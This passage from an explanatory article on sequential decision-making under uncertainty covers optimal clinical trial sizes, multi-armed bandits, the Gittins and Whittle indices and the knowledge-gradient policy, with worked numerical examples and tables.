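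After the trial, the doctor is likely to choose wrongly only if the true rate is close to 1/2. The standard error of the estimate is about 1/(2√n), so the chance that the true rate is close enough to cause a mistake falls in proportion to 1/√n. The cost of a typical mistake also falls in proportion to 1/√n. The expected loss for each later patient is therefore proportional to 1/n, and it works out at about 1/(8n). When N is much larger than n, the total loss is about

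n/8 + N/(8n),

which is smallest when n = √N.

For 100 patients, this gives a trial of 10. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports that the exact answer is 9. With a trial of 9, the doctor can expect about 60.3 successes, compared with 50 without a trial and 62.5 if the true rate were known in advance. When the population quadruples, the best trial size only about doubles, and for a million patients it is about 1,000.

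Cheng and colleagues showed that the square-root rule holds when outcomes are successes or failures. Stallard and colleagues later showed that it holds much more generally, including for other kinds of outcome and for trials that compare two uncertain treatments. If the doctor instead discounts each successive patient by a factor γ, the rule holds with 1/(1 − γ) in place of N. At γ = 0.99, the trial should be about as large as for a population of 100.

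The trial grows like the square root of T under the uniform prior, but like T^(2/3) in the two-batch result. For a million patients, the two rules give trials of about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The larger trial protects against the most harmful difference between the treatments, which is one just small enough for the trial to miss. Such a small difference is unlikely under the uniform prior, so the smaller trial is enough on average, and a doctor who trusts the prior should use it.

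For a small population, a trial may not be worth its cost. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* gives an example with a fixed cost of $1 million, where the best trial size is zero if there are fewer than about 3,000 patients. The decision-maker should then approve the new treatment based on the prior alone. Above that number, the best size again grows roughly like √N. In practice, trial designers usually fix the acceptable error rates instead, without considering how many people have the disease. Stallard and colleagues say that basing trial size on population size has very rarely been done.

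### When learning first is the better plan

If test results don't count as payoffs, there is no reason to shorten the testing phase to avoid using the worse arm. In the example with a fixed test and Δ = 0.1, the test accounted for 228 of the total regret of 265. A laboratory would not incur that regret, though it would still need materials and time for the tests. Doubling the number of tests would cut the remaining regret from 37 to about 0.1.

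Slow feedback is another reason to learn in stages, especially if many tests can run in parallel. Perchet and colleagues discuss a study that checked patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. With their batch sizes, such a study would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need as many as 56 batches, or 28 years. Halving the regret would hardly justify such a delay, since patients outside the study would also be waiting for the answer.

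Switching between options can also be expensive, as when a government changes its industrial policy. A policy with batches can use one arm for the first half of each batch and the other arm for the second half. If it starts each new batch with the arm it used last, it switches at most once per batch. Perchet and colleagues show that on the order of log log T switches are enough to achieve the best worst-case growth rate.

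Finally, some choices are irreversible. A company that builds a factory for one product can't easily switch it to another after a bad year, so it should learn before it builds, as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth the cost and the delay. In the five-round example, the adaptive plan would lose its whole advantage over the fixed one if the choice after the first trial were permanent.

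The same comparison comes up when the unknown is what another person wants. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two ways of designing a robot to help someone. In reward learning, the robot first infers the person's goals from feedback and then acts on its estimate. In assistance, it infers them while acting alongside the person. The paper shows that reward learning is equivalent to a special case of assistance in which all communication comes before any action.

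In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't yet say which filling they want. With assistance, the robot can do useful work before it has finished learning. It can make the crust straight away, since every pie needs one, and ask about the filling later. It can also skip questions that turn out not to matter, and learn from watching which ingredients the person picks up. But assistance problems are computationally harder to solve, because the robot has to plan for what it might learn later, and the plan depends on a good model of how the person behaves.

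## When can the online problem be solved exactly?

The backward calculation for the safe and risky arms only had to keep track of successes and failures on one arm. Each further uncertain arm adds two more counts, and the calculation has to cover every combination of them. With K success-or-failure arms and up to n observations, the number of possible belief states is

(n + 2K)! / (n! × (2K)!).

| Uncertain arms | Belief states with up to 100 observations |
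|---|---|
| 1 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 47 trillion |

Normally distributed payoffs are harder still, because m can take any value and has to be approximated with a grid of points.

### Direct calculation with two arms

For two success-or-failure arms, direct calculation can solve problems with many more rounds than most researchers assumed. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) lists the horizons reached in earlier papers. A Univac computer with 54 kilobytes of memory solved a 25-round problem in 1964. Donald Berry reached 100 rounds in 1978, and none of the papers from the next forty years reported a limit above 240.

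On an ordinary computer, Jacko's program solves problems of about 1,000 rounds in minutes, 2,000 in hours and 4,000 in days. With 32 gigabytes of memory, it can store the best choice in every belief state for problems of up to 1,440 rounds, or compute only the first choice and the expected total for up to 4,440 rounds.

With uniform priors on two drugs, the better drug has an expected success rate of 2/3, so a doctor who knew which one it was could expect 2,000 successes among 3,000 patients. A doctor who starts without knowing and follows the optimal policy can expect only about five fewer. That difference is an average over the prior, and Jacko found that other policies sometimes do better for particular pairs of true success rates.

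Restricting the choices makes the calculation far smaller. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) considers a trial that treats patients in pairs, one with each drug, so the only decision is when to stop. The number of pairs determines how many patients have had each drug, so the belief state needs only the two success counts. Solving a trial of 200 pairs takes about 2.7 million evaluations, which a standard computer finishes in under a second. If the doctor could give either drug to each of the 400 patients, there would be about 1.1 billion belief states.

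### The Gittins index

In 1972, the statisticians John Gittins and David Jones presented a solution for any number of independent arms, with discounted payoffs and no last round. Few people had expected one. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell a story about an eminent researcher who was asked what he would say if someone had solved the problem. He replied that it was "not of such a nature that it *can* be solved".

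The solution is an index policy, which gives each arm a score based on the beliefs about that arm alone and plays the arm with the highest score. The score is the *Gittins index*:

G = max over τ of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) ] / E[ 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) ].

Here r₀ is the payoff from the next play of the arm, r₁ the payoff from the one after that, and so on. The number of plays, τ, is at least one, and the decision to stop can depend only on results already seen. The index is therefore the highest discounted payoff per unit of discounted time that the arm can provide if the decision-maker can stop after any play. It is never below m, because stopping after one play gives exactly m.

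An equivalent definition uses a fixed payment. Suppose the only alternative to the arm is a known payment λ in every round. Playing the arm for a while and then taking λ is better than taking λ throughout if the arm's discounted payoff exceeds λ times the discounted time spent on it. The highest ratio above is therefore the largest λ that some stopping rule can match. At this payment, the decision-maker is indifferent between starting with the arm and never trying it. The risky arm's break-even payoffs from earlier are the same idea with a fixed horizon.

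### A worked index

Take the risky arm with its uniform prior and γ = 0.9. Stopping after one play gives a ratio of 0.5. A better rule is to stop at the first failure. Under a uniform prior, the chance of t successes in a row is 1/(t + 1), so the ratio is

(1/2 + 0.9/3 + 0.9²/4 + …) / (1 + 0.9/2 + 0.9²/3 + …) = 1.732 / 2.558 = 0.677.

A decision-maker who tolerates one failure, provided the first two plays succeed, gets 0.693. The best rule tolerates more failures after longer runs of success and gives 0.703. This value agrees with the table of indices at γ = 0.9 in Weber's lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*. Part of the table is below, where α and β are the parameters of the current beta distribution.

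| | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.7029 | 0.8001 | 0.8452 | 0.8723 |
| β = 2 | 0.5001 | 0.6346 | 0.7072 | 0.7539 |
| β = 3 | 0.3796 | 0.5163 | 0.6010 | 0.6579 |

The best stopping rule for an arm is to keep playing it until its index falls below its starting value, here 0.7029. One success followed by a failure gives α = β = 2 and an index of 0.6346, so the decision-maker should stop. Two successes followed by a failure give an index of 0.7072, just high enough to continue.

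An arm with a lower m can have a higher index. With α = 2 and β = 3, m is 0.40 and the index is 0.5163. With α = 6 and β = 7, m is 0.46 but the index is 0.5156, because this arm's longer record leaves less to learn about it.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, describes a simple way to calculate Gittins indices. The program starts with a trial payment λ and works backwards to check whether the arm is worth trying at that payment. It then raises or lowers λ and repeats, halving the range of possible values each time. Thirteen halvings shrink a range of 0.5 to less than 0.0001. Since there is no last round to work backwards from, the program starts 200 plays ahead and assumes no further learning after that.

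Calculating the index for all 5,151 belief states that one arm can reach in up to 100 observations took just over four minutes. Arms with the same type of payoff can share this table of indices, so a problem with five such arms still needs only 5,151 indices, although it has 47 trillion combined belief states. Edwards points out that small errors in the table do little harm because they change the choice only when two indices are almost equal.

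The index rises with γ. At γ = 0.99, stopping at the first failure gives 0.79 for the uniform prior, so the index is at least that high. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) tabulates the index for this discount factor. For an arm with normal payoffs, the index is m plus a bonus that depends on s, γ and the noise. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that as γ approaches 1, this index approaches the value that the arm's true mean falls below with probability γ.

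There is no general formula for the index, even with normal payoffs. According to Scully and Terenin, the fastest general algorithm for an arm with a finite number of states has a running time that grows more slowly than the cube of that number. They regard computing the index for arms with a continuous range of states as a significant open problem.

### Why playing the highest index is optimal

The theorem has many proofs. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives an especially short one, which considers a gambler who has to pay for each play.

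A gambler pays a fixed charge for each play of a single arm, collects the payoffs, and may stop at any time. The *fair charge* is the highest charge at which the gambler would agree to play at least once, and it equals the Gittins index. For the risky arm it is 0.7029. At that charge, the first play loses about 0.20 on average, but after a success the gambler can keep playing an arm that now looks much better, at the same charge. With the best stopping rule, the gambler breaks even on average.

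If the index drops below the charge, the gambler would rather stop. Suppose the casino then cuts the charge to the new index, so that carrying on is just worthwhile, and never raises it. This *prevailing charge* is the lowest index the arm has had so far. For example, the risky arm's index starts at 0.7029, rises to 0.8001 after a success, and drops to 0.6346 if the next play is a failure. The charge stays at 0.7029 until the failure, when it falls to 0.6346.

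Now let the gambler choose among several arms, paying the prevailing charge of whichever arm they play. The proof has three steps.

1. No policy makes an expected profit. No arm offers one by itself, and playing other arms in between changes neither its payoffs nor its charges. Under any policy, the expected discounted payoffs are therefore at most equal to the expected discounted charges.
2. Always playing the arm with the highest prevailing charge maximises the discounted charges. Each arm's charges can only fall, so this policy puts all the charges in decreasing order. In Weber's example, one arm has charges of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and so on, and another has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2 and so on. The gambler pays 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4 and so on. At γ = 0.9, swapping the 15 with the 10 that follows it would lower the total by 0.45.
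3. The Gittins policy breaks even. The arm with the highest index also has the highest prevailing charge, and the gambler leaves it only when its charge has just fallen. They never give up an arm that still has an expected profit to make up for earlier losses.

Payoffs are no higher than charges under any policy, and the Gittins policy makes the charges as high as possible. Since its payoffs equal its charges, no other policy can have a higher expected payoff.

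### What happens when a condition fails

The theorem requires independent arms, one play per round, no change in unplayed arms, no penalty for switching arms, and a constant discount factor γ with no last round. In the examples below, γ is 0.9 unless the horizon is fixed.

The index policy can be suboptimal when beliefs about the arms are correlated. Suppose exactly one of ten arms gives a reward of 1 in every round and the others give nothing. An eleventh arm always gives the same reward, between 0.01 and 0.10, which identifies the good arm: 0.01 means the first arm, 0.02 the second, and so on. Each of the ten arms has an index of about 0.53, while the eleventh has an index of at most 0.10. The index policy therefore searches through the ten arms, for an expected discounted total of 6.5. Playing the eleventh arm once and then switching to the good one gives 9.1. The index policy misses this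 because an arm's index ignores what that arm reveals about the others. Full independence is slightly more than the policy needs to be optimal. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) proves optimality under a form of conditional independence.

Playing the arms with the highest indices can be suboptimal when the decision-maker plays two arms per round. Suppose two arms pay 10 once and then nothing, a third pays 9 on each of its first three plays and then nothing, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round. The highest-index policy collects both tens in the first round and then the nines one at a time, for a total of 41.95. Collecting a ten and a nine in each of the first two rounds, and then the last nine, gives 43.39. Starting the third arm early is better because it can be played only once per round.

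*Switching costs.* One arm pays 10 on its first play and 5 on every later play, while another always pays 6. If switching were free, the best plan would be to play the first arm once and then change. If switching costs 5, this plan earns 59.5, compared with 60 from playing the second arm throughout. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1994 that with switching costs no index can always lead to the optimal choice, even if it takes the cost into account.

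With a fixed horizon, the arm with the higher break-even payoff isn't always the best one to start with. Suppose there are two rounds and no discounting. Arm A is equally likely to be an arm that always succeeds or one that always fails. Arm B has a 2/7 chance of being an arm that always succeeds and a 5/7 chance of being one that succeeds half the time. B has the higher m (0.643 against 0.5) and a slightly higher break-even payoff (0.674 against 0.667). But starting with B gives an expected total of 1.286, and starting with A gives 1.321. If A fails, the decision-maker can switch to B, which has an expected payoff of 0.643. If B fails, both arms have an expected payoff of 0.5. The break-even payoffs don't reflect this difference because each is based on a choice between one arm and a constant payment.

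*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* gives an example with normal payoffs in which the index policy chooses the second arm once that arm's m exceeds about 0.082, although choosing it is optimal only above about 0.116. The practical loss seems to be small, since the index and optimal policies were almost indistinguishable in the paper's simulations with two arms and short horizons.

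The theorem still holds under some other changes to the problem. In a *branching bandit*, playing an arm replaces it with new arms. *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (2025) uses this model for health workers who test an infected person's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. An index policy is optimal if the network has no loops, because each person tested then opens a separate branch. With loops, two branches can lead to the same person, so they are no longer independent. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) proves a similar result for an attacker moving through a computer network in steps arranged in sequence and in parallel.

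*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) extends index policies to searches, such as hiring, that must meet a constraint on average, and shows that the indices can be computed in polynomial time. Index policies are also useful when there is nothing to learn. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a trader who accepts or rejects random offers from a known distribution.

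### Arms that change while nobody plays them

Suppose one arm holds a payment of 8 that expires unless the decision-maker takes it now, and another holds a payment of 10 that stays available. The index policy takes the 10 and loses the 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the 8 first earns 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17.

Arms that can change while unplayed are called *restless*. In 1988, the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed an index for them. An arm's *Whittle index* is the subsidy for each round of rest that would make playing the arm and resting it equally good. If resting arms don't change, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index.

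When the decision-maker must play exactly M arms in every round, the choices for different arms depend on each other. Whittle derived the index by requiring M arms only on average, which allows a common subsidy for resting to enforce the limit and makes each arm a separate problem. The index makes sense only if resting, once it is the better choice, remains so as the subsidy rises, a condition called *indexability*.

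Even when the index exists, the index policy may not be optimal. In the example above, the Whittle indices are again 8 and 10, so the decision-maker still loses the expiring payment. Whittle conjectured that the policy becomes nearly optimal as the number of arms and the number played per round grow in proportion. Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss proved this in 1990, under some technical conditions.

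There is probably no practical exact method for all restless bandits. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computer takes.

A fixed horizon makes even ordinary arms restless. The risky arm's break-even payoff falls from 0.636 with five rounds left to 0.616 with four, even if nobody plays the arm in between. As Jacko explains, one can add the number of rounds left to each arm's state and use the Whittle index, which is then the break-even payoff for that number of rounds. In the numerical studies he cites, this outperforms a Gittins index with a discount factor. It saves little computation with two arms, since each arm's state has three numbers and the whole problem's state has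 only four, but the saving becomes large as the number of arms grows.

### Is the offline problem easier?

Some offline problems have an exact index solution too. In the economist Martin Weitzman's *Pandora's box* problem, a decision-maker faces several closed boxes with prizes of unknown value. Opening a box costs money and reveals its prize exactly. The decision-maker can stop at any time and keep one prize from an open box. The index G of a closed box with prize v and opening cost c solves

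E[ max(v − G, 0) ] = c.

A box's index is the value of the prize already in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. The best policy is to open the unopened box with the highest index, and to stop when the best prize found is at least as high as every remaining index.

Scully and Terenin give an example in which the decision-maker already has a prize of 10 and can open either of two boxes for 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. If only one more box could be opened, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But when both can be opened, the second should be opened first because it has the higher index, 13 against 12. This order gives an expected 11.4 after costs, compared with 11.3 for the other order. If the decision-maker opens the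 first box and finds 14, it is no longer worth paying to look for the 18.

The laboratory with forty compounds can't use this rule, because it has a fixed budget for its tests and may develop a compound without testing it again, or at all. Scully and Terenin explain that the index policy is no longer optimal in general when the decision-maker can take a box unopened.

Computer scientists call this problem *budgeted learning*. Omid Madani, Daniel Lizotte and Russell Greiner proved in 2004 that it is *NP-hard* in general, so a fast exact method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast exact method. Part of the difficulty is clear when tests have different prices. The laboratory must then find the most valuable combination of tests that fits the budget, much like packing items of different sizes into a suitcase, and the results of early tests change the value of later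 ones.

Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala developed fast policies that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff. *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications* (2008) obtains the same kind of guarantee from an index for each arm.

Removing the payoffs from the test phase therefore doesn't necessarily make a problem easier. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Gittins's theorem requires an infinite horizon and budgeted learning has a fixed number of tests. The closest online equivalent is the fixed-horizon problem, which the theorem doesn't cover either. Backward calculation can solve both problems, and *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) describes it for the offline case. The offline calculation has to cover the same belief states as the online one, so adding arms makes it impractical just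 as quickly.

### When actions don't affect what is learned

The problem is much simpler if the decision-maker chooses what to observe separately from what to do. Annie Liang, Xiaosheng Mu and Vasilis Syrgkanis studied a decision-maker who takes an action in each round and picks which of several related sources to observe. The action earns a payoff but provides no information. They proved that, if beliefs are normal, the best choice of sources is *myopic* after a finite number of rounds, meaning that the decision-maker can take whichever observation is most useful now. With enough observations per round, this is true from the first round.

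The proof relies on normal beliefs, under which an observation shrinks s by the same amount whatever the result. If one sequence of observations makes the uncertainty as small as possible in every round, it is the best one for any decision. Myopic choices can still go wrong early on, when two sources are useful only together. Suppose one source reports the quantity of interest plus an unknown bias, and another reports only the bias. Observing the bias first has no immediate value, even though it makes the other source much more useful later.

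Control engineers studied the same question for machines. Suppose a ship's position changes by the thrust u plus some random drift, and the navigator measures the position with a noisy instrument. Because the navigator knows u, the thrust moves the true position and the estimate by the same amount, so the uncertainty after the next measurement doesn't depend on u. The navigator can make the best estimate of the position and then steer as if it were exact, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*. This is optimal when the system is linear, the noise is normal and the penalty is quadratic in the errors and the thrust.

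This changes if the navigator doesn't know how strongly the ship responds to thrust. Suppose a thrust of u moves the ship by b × u, where b is unknown. If u = 0, the next measurement gives no information about b. Otherwise, if the navigator knows the starting position and the measured movement has an error variance of σ², the measurement adds u²/σ² to the precision of the estimate of b. Doubling the thrust gives four times as much information, so it may be worth pushing harder than the course requires to steer better later.

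The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this *dual control* in 1960, because each action both steers the system and tests it. In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse showed that for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds only when this dual effect is absent. Bandit problems always have the dual effect, since the decision-maker can learn about an arm only by playing it.

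## How does the knowledge gradient value an observation made before the decision?

Backward calculation is far too slow for the laboratory with forty compounds, so the laboratory needs a rule that is easy to compute and performs almost as well. In *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (1996), Shanti Gupta and Klaus Miescke proposed choosing each observation as if it were the last one before the decision. Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik developed the theory in 2008 and called the rule the *knowledge-gradient policy*.

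The policy always tests the arm with the highest ν, the expected rise in the highest posterior mean from that test. Yang, Gao and Ho (2023) explain in *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* that this ignores how the test affects the value of later ones. The highest mean at the end equals the highest mean now plus the changes from all the remaining tests, but the policy maximises only the expected next change.

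### The formula

Suppose beliefs are normal and independent, and a single test has noise with standard deviation σ. Before the test, the new estimate m′ is itself uncertain. It has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s̃, where

s̃² = s² − s′² = s⁴ / (s² + σ²)

and s′ is the posterior standard deviation after the test. The more uncertainty a test will remove, the further the estimate is likely to move. For the compound with s = 10 and σ = 20, s² falls from 100 to 80, so s̃² is 20 and s̃ is about 4.5.

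The *gap* is the distance between m and the highest mean among the other arms. If the arm is behind, a test helps only when m′ rises by more than the gap, and the gain is the excess. With Z as a standard normal variable, the expected gain is

E[ max(s̃Z − gap, 0) ] = s̃ φ(gap/s̃) − gap × Φ(−gap/s̃),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that Z falls below z. Setting f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z) shortens this to

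ν = s̃ f(−gap/s̃).

If the arm is ahead, a test helps when m′ falls below the runner-up's mean, because the decision-maker can then switch to the runner-up. The same formula applies because the normal distribution is symmetric, but the gap is now between the arm's current mean and the runner-up's.

In an example with two arms and σ = 2, arm A has m = 1 and s = 0.5, and arm B has m = 0 and s = 2. For B, s̃ is 4/√8 = 1.414 and the gap is 1, so ν is about 0.20. An observation of B above 2, which has a probability of 24 percent, would raise B's mean above A's, by 0.83 on average. For A, s̃ is 0.12. A's mean would have to fall by more than eight times that much to change the decision, so ν is about 10⁻¹⁸. The policy therefore tests B.

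The commuter's friend can use the same formula to choose which of the five routes to drive. Shorter times are better here, but the formula is symmetric, so nothing else changes. Suppose the time of a single drive varies around the route's average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

| Estimated time | s | s̃ | Gap | ν (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 6 | 3.1 | 2 | 0.48 |
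| 26 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 28 | 10 | 7.1 | 6 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 12 | 9.2 | 8 | 0.98 |

The friend should drive the 30-minute route, which looks the slowest. If the commuter then settles on one route, this drive saves an expected 0.98 minutes on every later trip. Driving the 22-minute route would save only 0.06 minutes, since one more drive would rarely change the commuter's mind about it.

### When the policy is optimal

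The policy is optimal by construction when one test is left, and with two arms it is optimal for any number of tests. Two arms always have the same gap, so the policy picks the one with the larger s̃. The final choice depends only on which estimate is higher, so tests are worth more the further they can move the difference between the two estimates. Each further test of an arm adds less to the variance of that difference than the one before, so choosing the test that adds the most each time also gives the largest total.

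None of this depends on the results, so the decision-maker could write down the whole schedule on the first day. In the example, the policy tests B fifteen times, until its s has also fallen to 0.5, and then divides the remaining tests equally.

With more than two arms, the policy is generally not optimal, but it is certain to find the best arm as the number of tests grows without limit. Under independent normal beliefs, ν is positive for every arm whose mean is still uncertain. Repeated tests of one arm reduce its ν towards zero, so another arm eventually has the highest value. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik use the same idea in their proof for correlated beliefs, showing that in the limit no single test has any value.

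A *stationary* policy depends on current beliefs but not on how many tests remain. According to *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a list of work from Powell's research group, the knowledge gradient is the only stationary policy that is optimal both with one test left and in the limit. But optimality in the limit is a weak requirement here. Yang and colleagues point out that testing every arm equally often also finds the best arm eventually.

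### How quickly the chance of error falls

For a fixed set of true means, the probability of choosing the wrong arm after n tests eventually shrinks roughly like e^(−Γn). Two policies that are both guaranteed to find the best arm in the limit can have very different values of Γ. Yang and colleagues calculated Γ for the knowledge gradient and proved that it is generally below the highest possible value.

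This happens because of how the policy divides its tests. After nᵢ tests of arm i, s̃ is close to σ/nᵢ. The policy keeps the values of ν roughly in balance, so when the noise is equal, gap × nᵢ must be about the same for every arm. Each arm therefore receives tests in inverse proportion to its gap, and the best arm receives only as many as the runner-up. The best arm should receive more, because its estimate affects the comparison with every other arm.

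Suppose nine of ten arms are equally far behind the best. The knowledge gradient policy ends up testing all ten equally, while the optimal split gives a quarter of the tests to the best arm and a twelfth to each of the others. By the formulas of Yang and colleagues, the knowledge gradient needs 25 percent more tests than the optimal split to reach the same long-run error probability. With 101 arms, it needs 67 percent more.

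The policy also spends too many tests on arms that are far behind. If one arm is close to the best and eight others are ten times as far from it, the policy gives each of those eight a tenth as many tests as the close arm, when about a two-hundredth would be right. In this case, the policy needs 37 percent more tests than the best way of dividing them.

Yang and colleagues' remedy still looks one test ahead, but it maximises the probability of having identified the best arm instead of the expected payoff of the chosen arm. That probability has no simple formula for more than two arms, so they add up the approximate chances that each rival is better than the current leader. They prove that this *improved knowledge gradient* reaches the highest possible Γ. A top-two sampling rule can match it only by giving the leader exactly the right share of tests, which depends on the unknown means. The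 improved rule also extends to tasks such as finding every arm within a set distance of the best, for which the original has no obvious version.

In *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control*, Peng, Chong and colleagues (2017) wrote the Bellman equation for the offline problem and replaced its value function with an approximation. They prove that, for independent normal observations, the resulting rule is optimal both one step ahead and asymptotically.

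Probability of error is a fair way to judge how fast a policy designed to maximise payoff improves. For a fixed set of means, simple regret is at least the smallest gap times the probability of error and at most the largest gap times that probability, so it falls at the same exponential rate. But these rates describe very large numbers of tests. With five tests per compound, the laboratory is nowhere near that limit, and its prior still matters a great deal.

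### A guarantee for a limited number of tests

Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, derived the first bound for a fixed number of tests, N. Under certain conditions, the policy achieves at least

1 − ((N − 1)/N)^N

of the best possible value. This is 100 percent for one test, 75 percent for two and 65 percent for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

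The bound requires the value of information to be *submodular*, which means that an extra test never adds more value to a set of tests than to a subset of it. The proof is then similar to the usual one for greedy methods. At any stage, the best single test closes at least 1/N of the remaining gap to the best possible value, because otherwise N more tests could not close the whole gap.

The bound also applies to an unusual measure, which Wang and Powell call the *prior value* of a policy. They calculate the expected value of each possible division of the tests among the arms as if the laboratory had fixed it on the first day, then average over the divisions that the policy might produce. This leaves out much of the benefit of adapting. A laboratory may test a compound for a tenth time because the first nine results put it close to the leader, which is when another test is most useful. The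 63 percent guarantee therefore does not cover the payoff of the compound the laboratory finally chooses.

Wang and Powell prove a similar bound for the actual expected payoff under a stronger condition, that a test never becomes more valuable after other tests, whatever their results. But they show that this condition fails for every independent normal prior when tests are noisy. For example, if the leading compound does badly in a test, its lead over the second-ranked compound shrinks, and testing the second-ranked compound becomes more valuable.

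The weaker condition provably holds for two arms with equal prior means, where the policy is already known to be optimal. With unequal prior means, it holds once both arms have been tested enough times, provided the prior uncertainty is large enough relative to the gap between the means. With more than two arms, the condition must be checked numerically.

Their simulations are a better guide to how well the policy works. They compared it with five others on two test problems, with five times as many observations as options. One problem was to choose how much stock to order, from 21 to 120 units, when demand was random. The knowledge gradient was competitive with or clearly better than the other policies, especially early on. No policy was best on both problems by every measure, and policies with theoretical guarantees did not reliably do better than those without.

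### When one test is worth almost nothing

The assumption of diminishing returns can fail badly. Suppose a well-tested compound is known to score 60, and a new one has an expected score of 50 with s = 10. A single test of the new compound has noise with a standard deviation of 40. The formula for ν also gives the value of n tests together, if s̃² is replaced by

s̃²(n) = s² × n / (n + σ²/s²).

| Tests of the new compound | Total value (points) | Value per test |
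|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.140 | 0.014 |
| 17 | 0.267 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.542 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.007 |

Ten tests are worth about 14,000 times as much as one. A single result gets a weight of only 1/17, so it would have to be above 220 to raise the estimate from 50 to above 60. The average of ten results only has to be above 76, which has a probability of about 5 percent. Each test adds more than the one before until about the eighth or ninth, after which each adds less. Perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.83 points.

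Information may not have diminishing returns, an observation that *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces to a 1984 paper by the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. A small amount of information has no value if it is too weak to change the decision, even if a larger amount would be useful. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied the consequences for choosing the best of several arms.

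The increasing returns come from the choice between arms. If the laboratory only wanted to estimate the new compound's score with the smallest expected squared error, the first test would reduce that error from 100 to 94.1 and the second to 88.9, a slightly smaller improvement. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, argue that plausible general claims about the value of information are false, so useful results must be limited to particular kinds of decision.

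Whether the returns to information diminish also depends on how information is measured. Whitmeyer shows that one natural measure always gives diminishing or constant returns, while another almost never does. For example, if an experiment reveals the exact score with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing, its value is p times the value of perfect knowledge, so doubling p doubles the value. But a laboratory that pays by the test still has to measure information in tests, and for noisy tests the table gives the relevant calculation.

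### What this does to the policy

If the laboratory has a fixed number of free tests and only these two compounds, the knowledge gradient policy is optimal despite increasing returns. Testing the well-known compound has no value, so the policy tests the new one every time.

The policy can fail if each test has a price. Suppose a test costs the equivalent of 0.005 points. The first test is worth far less than that, so a laboratory that compares ν with the price will not run any tests, even though ten tests together would be worth 0.140 points and cost 0.05.

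The knowledge gradient policy can also go wrong when the same tests could be used on another compound. For example, a third compound might be a slight variant of the well-known one, with an expected score of 60, s = 0.1 and test noise of only 0.5. One test of the variant is worth 0.008 points, so the policy tests it first and switches to the new compound only when another test of the variant is worth less than 0.00001 points. But ten tests of the variant are worth only 0.021 points in total, while ten tests of the new compound are worth 0.140.

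Success-or-failure payoffs make the problem worse, because a single result can move the estimate to only one of two values. In the safe-and-risky example, ν is zero after one failure, even though three more free tests together would be worth something. The argument that every uncertain arm has a positive ν depends on normal beliefs, so it doesn't hold here.

Frazier and Powell's remedy, KG(*), values several tests of the same arm together. For each arm, the policy finds the number of tests with the highest value per test, then tests the arm for which that value is greatest. The best number is 17 for the new compound, averaging 0.016 points per test, and one for the variant, at 0.008 points. KG(*) therefore starts with the new compound. It recalculates after each result, so it is not committed to all 17 tests.

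This assumes that the laboratory can run 17 tests. If it has only three left, using them all on the new compound is worth 0.0076 points, while using them all on the variant is worth 0.0131, so the original policy makes the better choice. Considering only numbers of tests that the laboratory can still run avoids this mistake. Another option is to value a fixed number of tests at once and choose that number by simulation.

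### Too many options

Frazier and Powell found that when there are many identical arms, it is often better to ignore some than to test them all equally. The original laboratory has forty compounds and two hundred tests. Suppose each compound has an expected score of 50 with s = 10, and the laboratory divides its tests equally among the compounds it chooses to test.

| Compounds included | Tests of each | Expected score of the chosen compound, σ = 20 | Expected score of the chosen compound, σ = 40 |
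|---|---|---|---|
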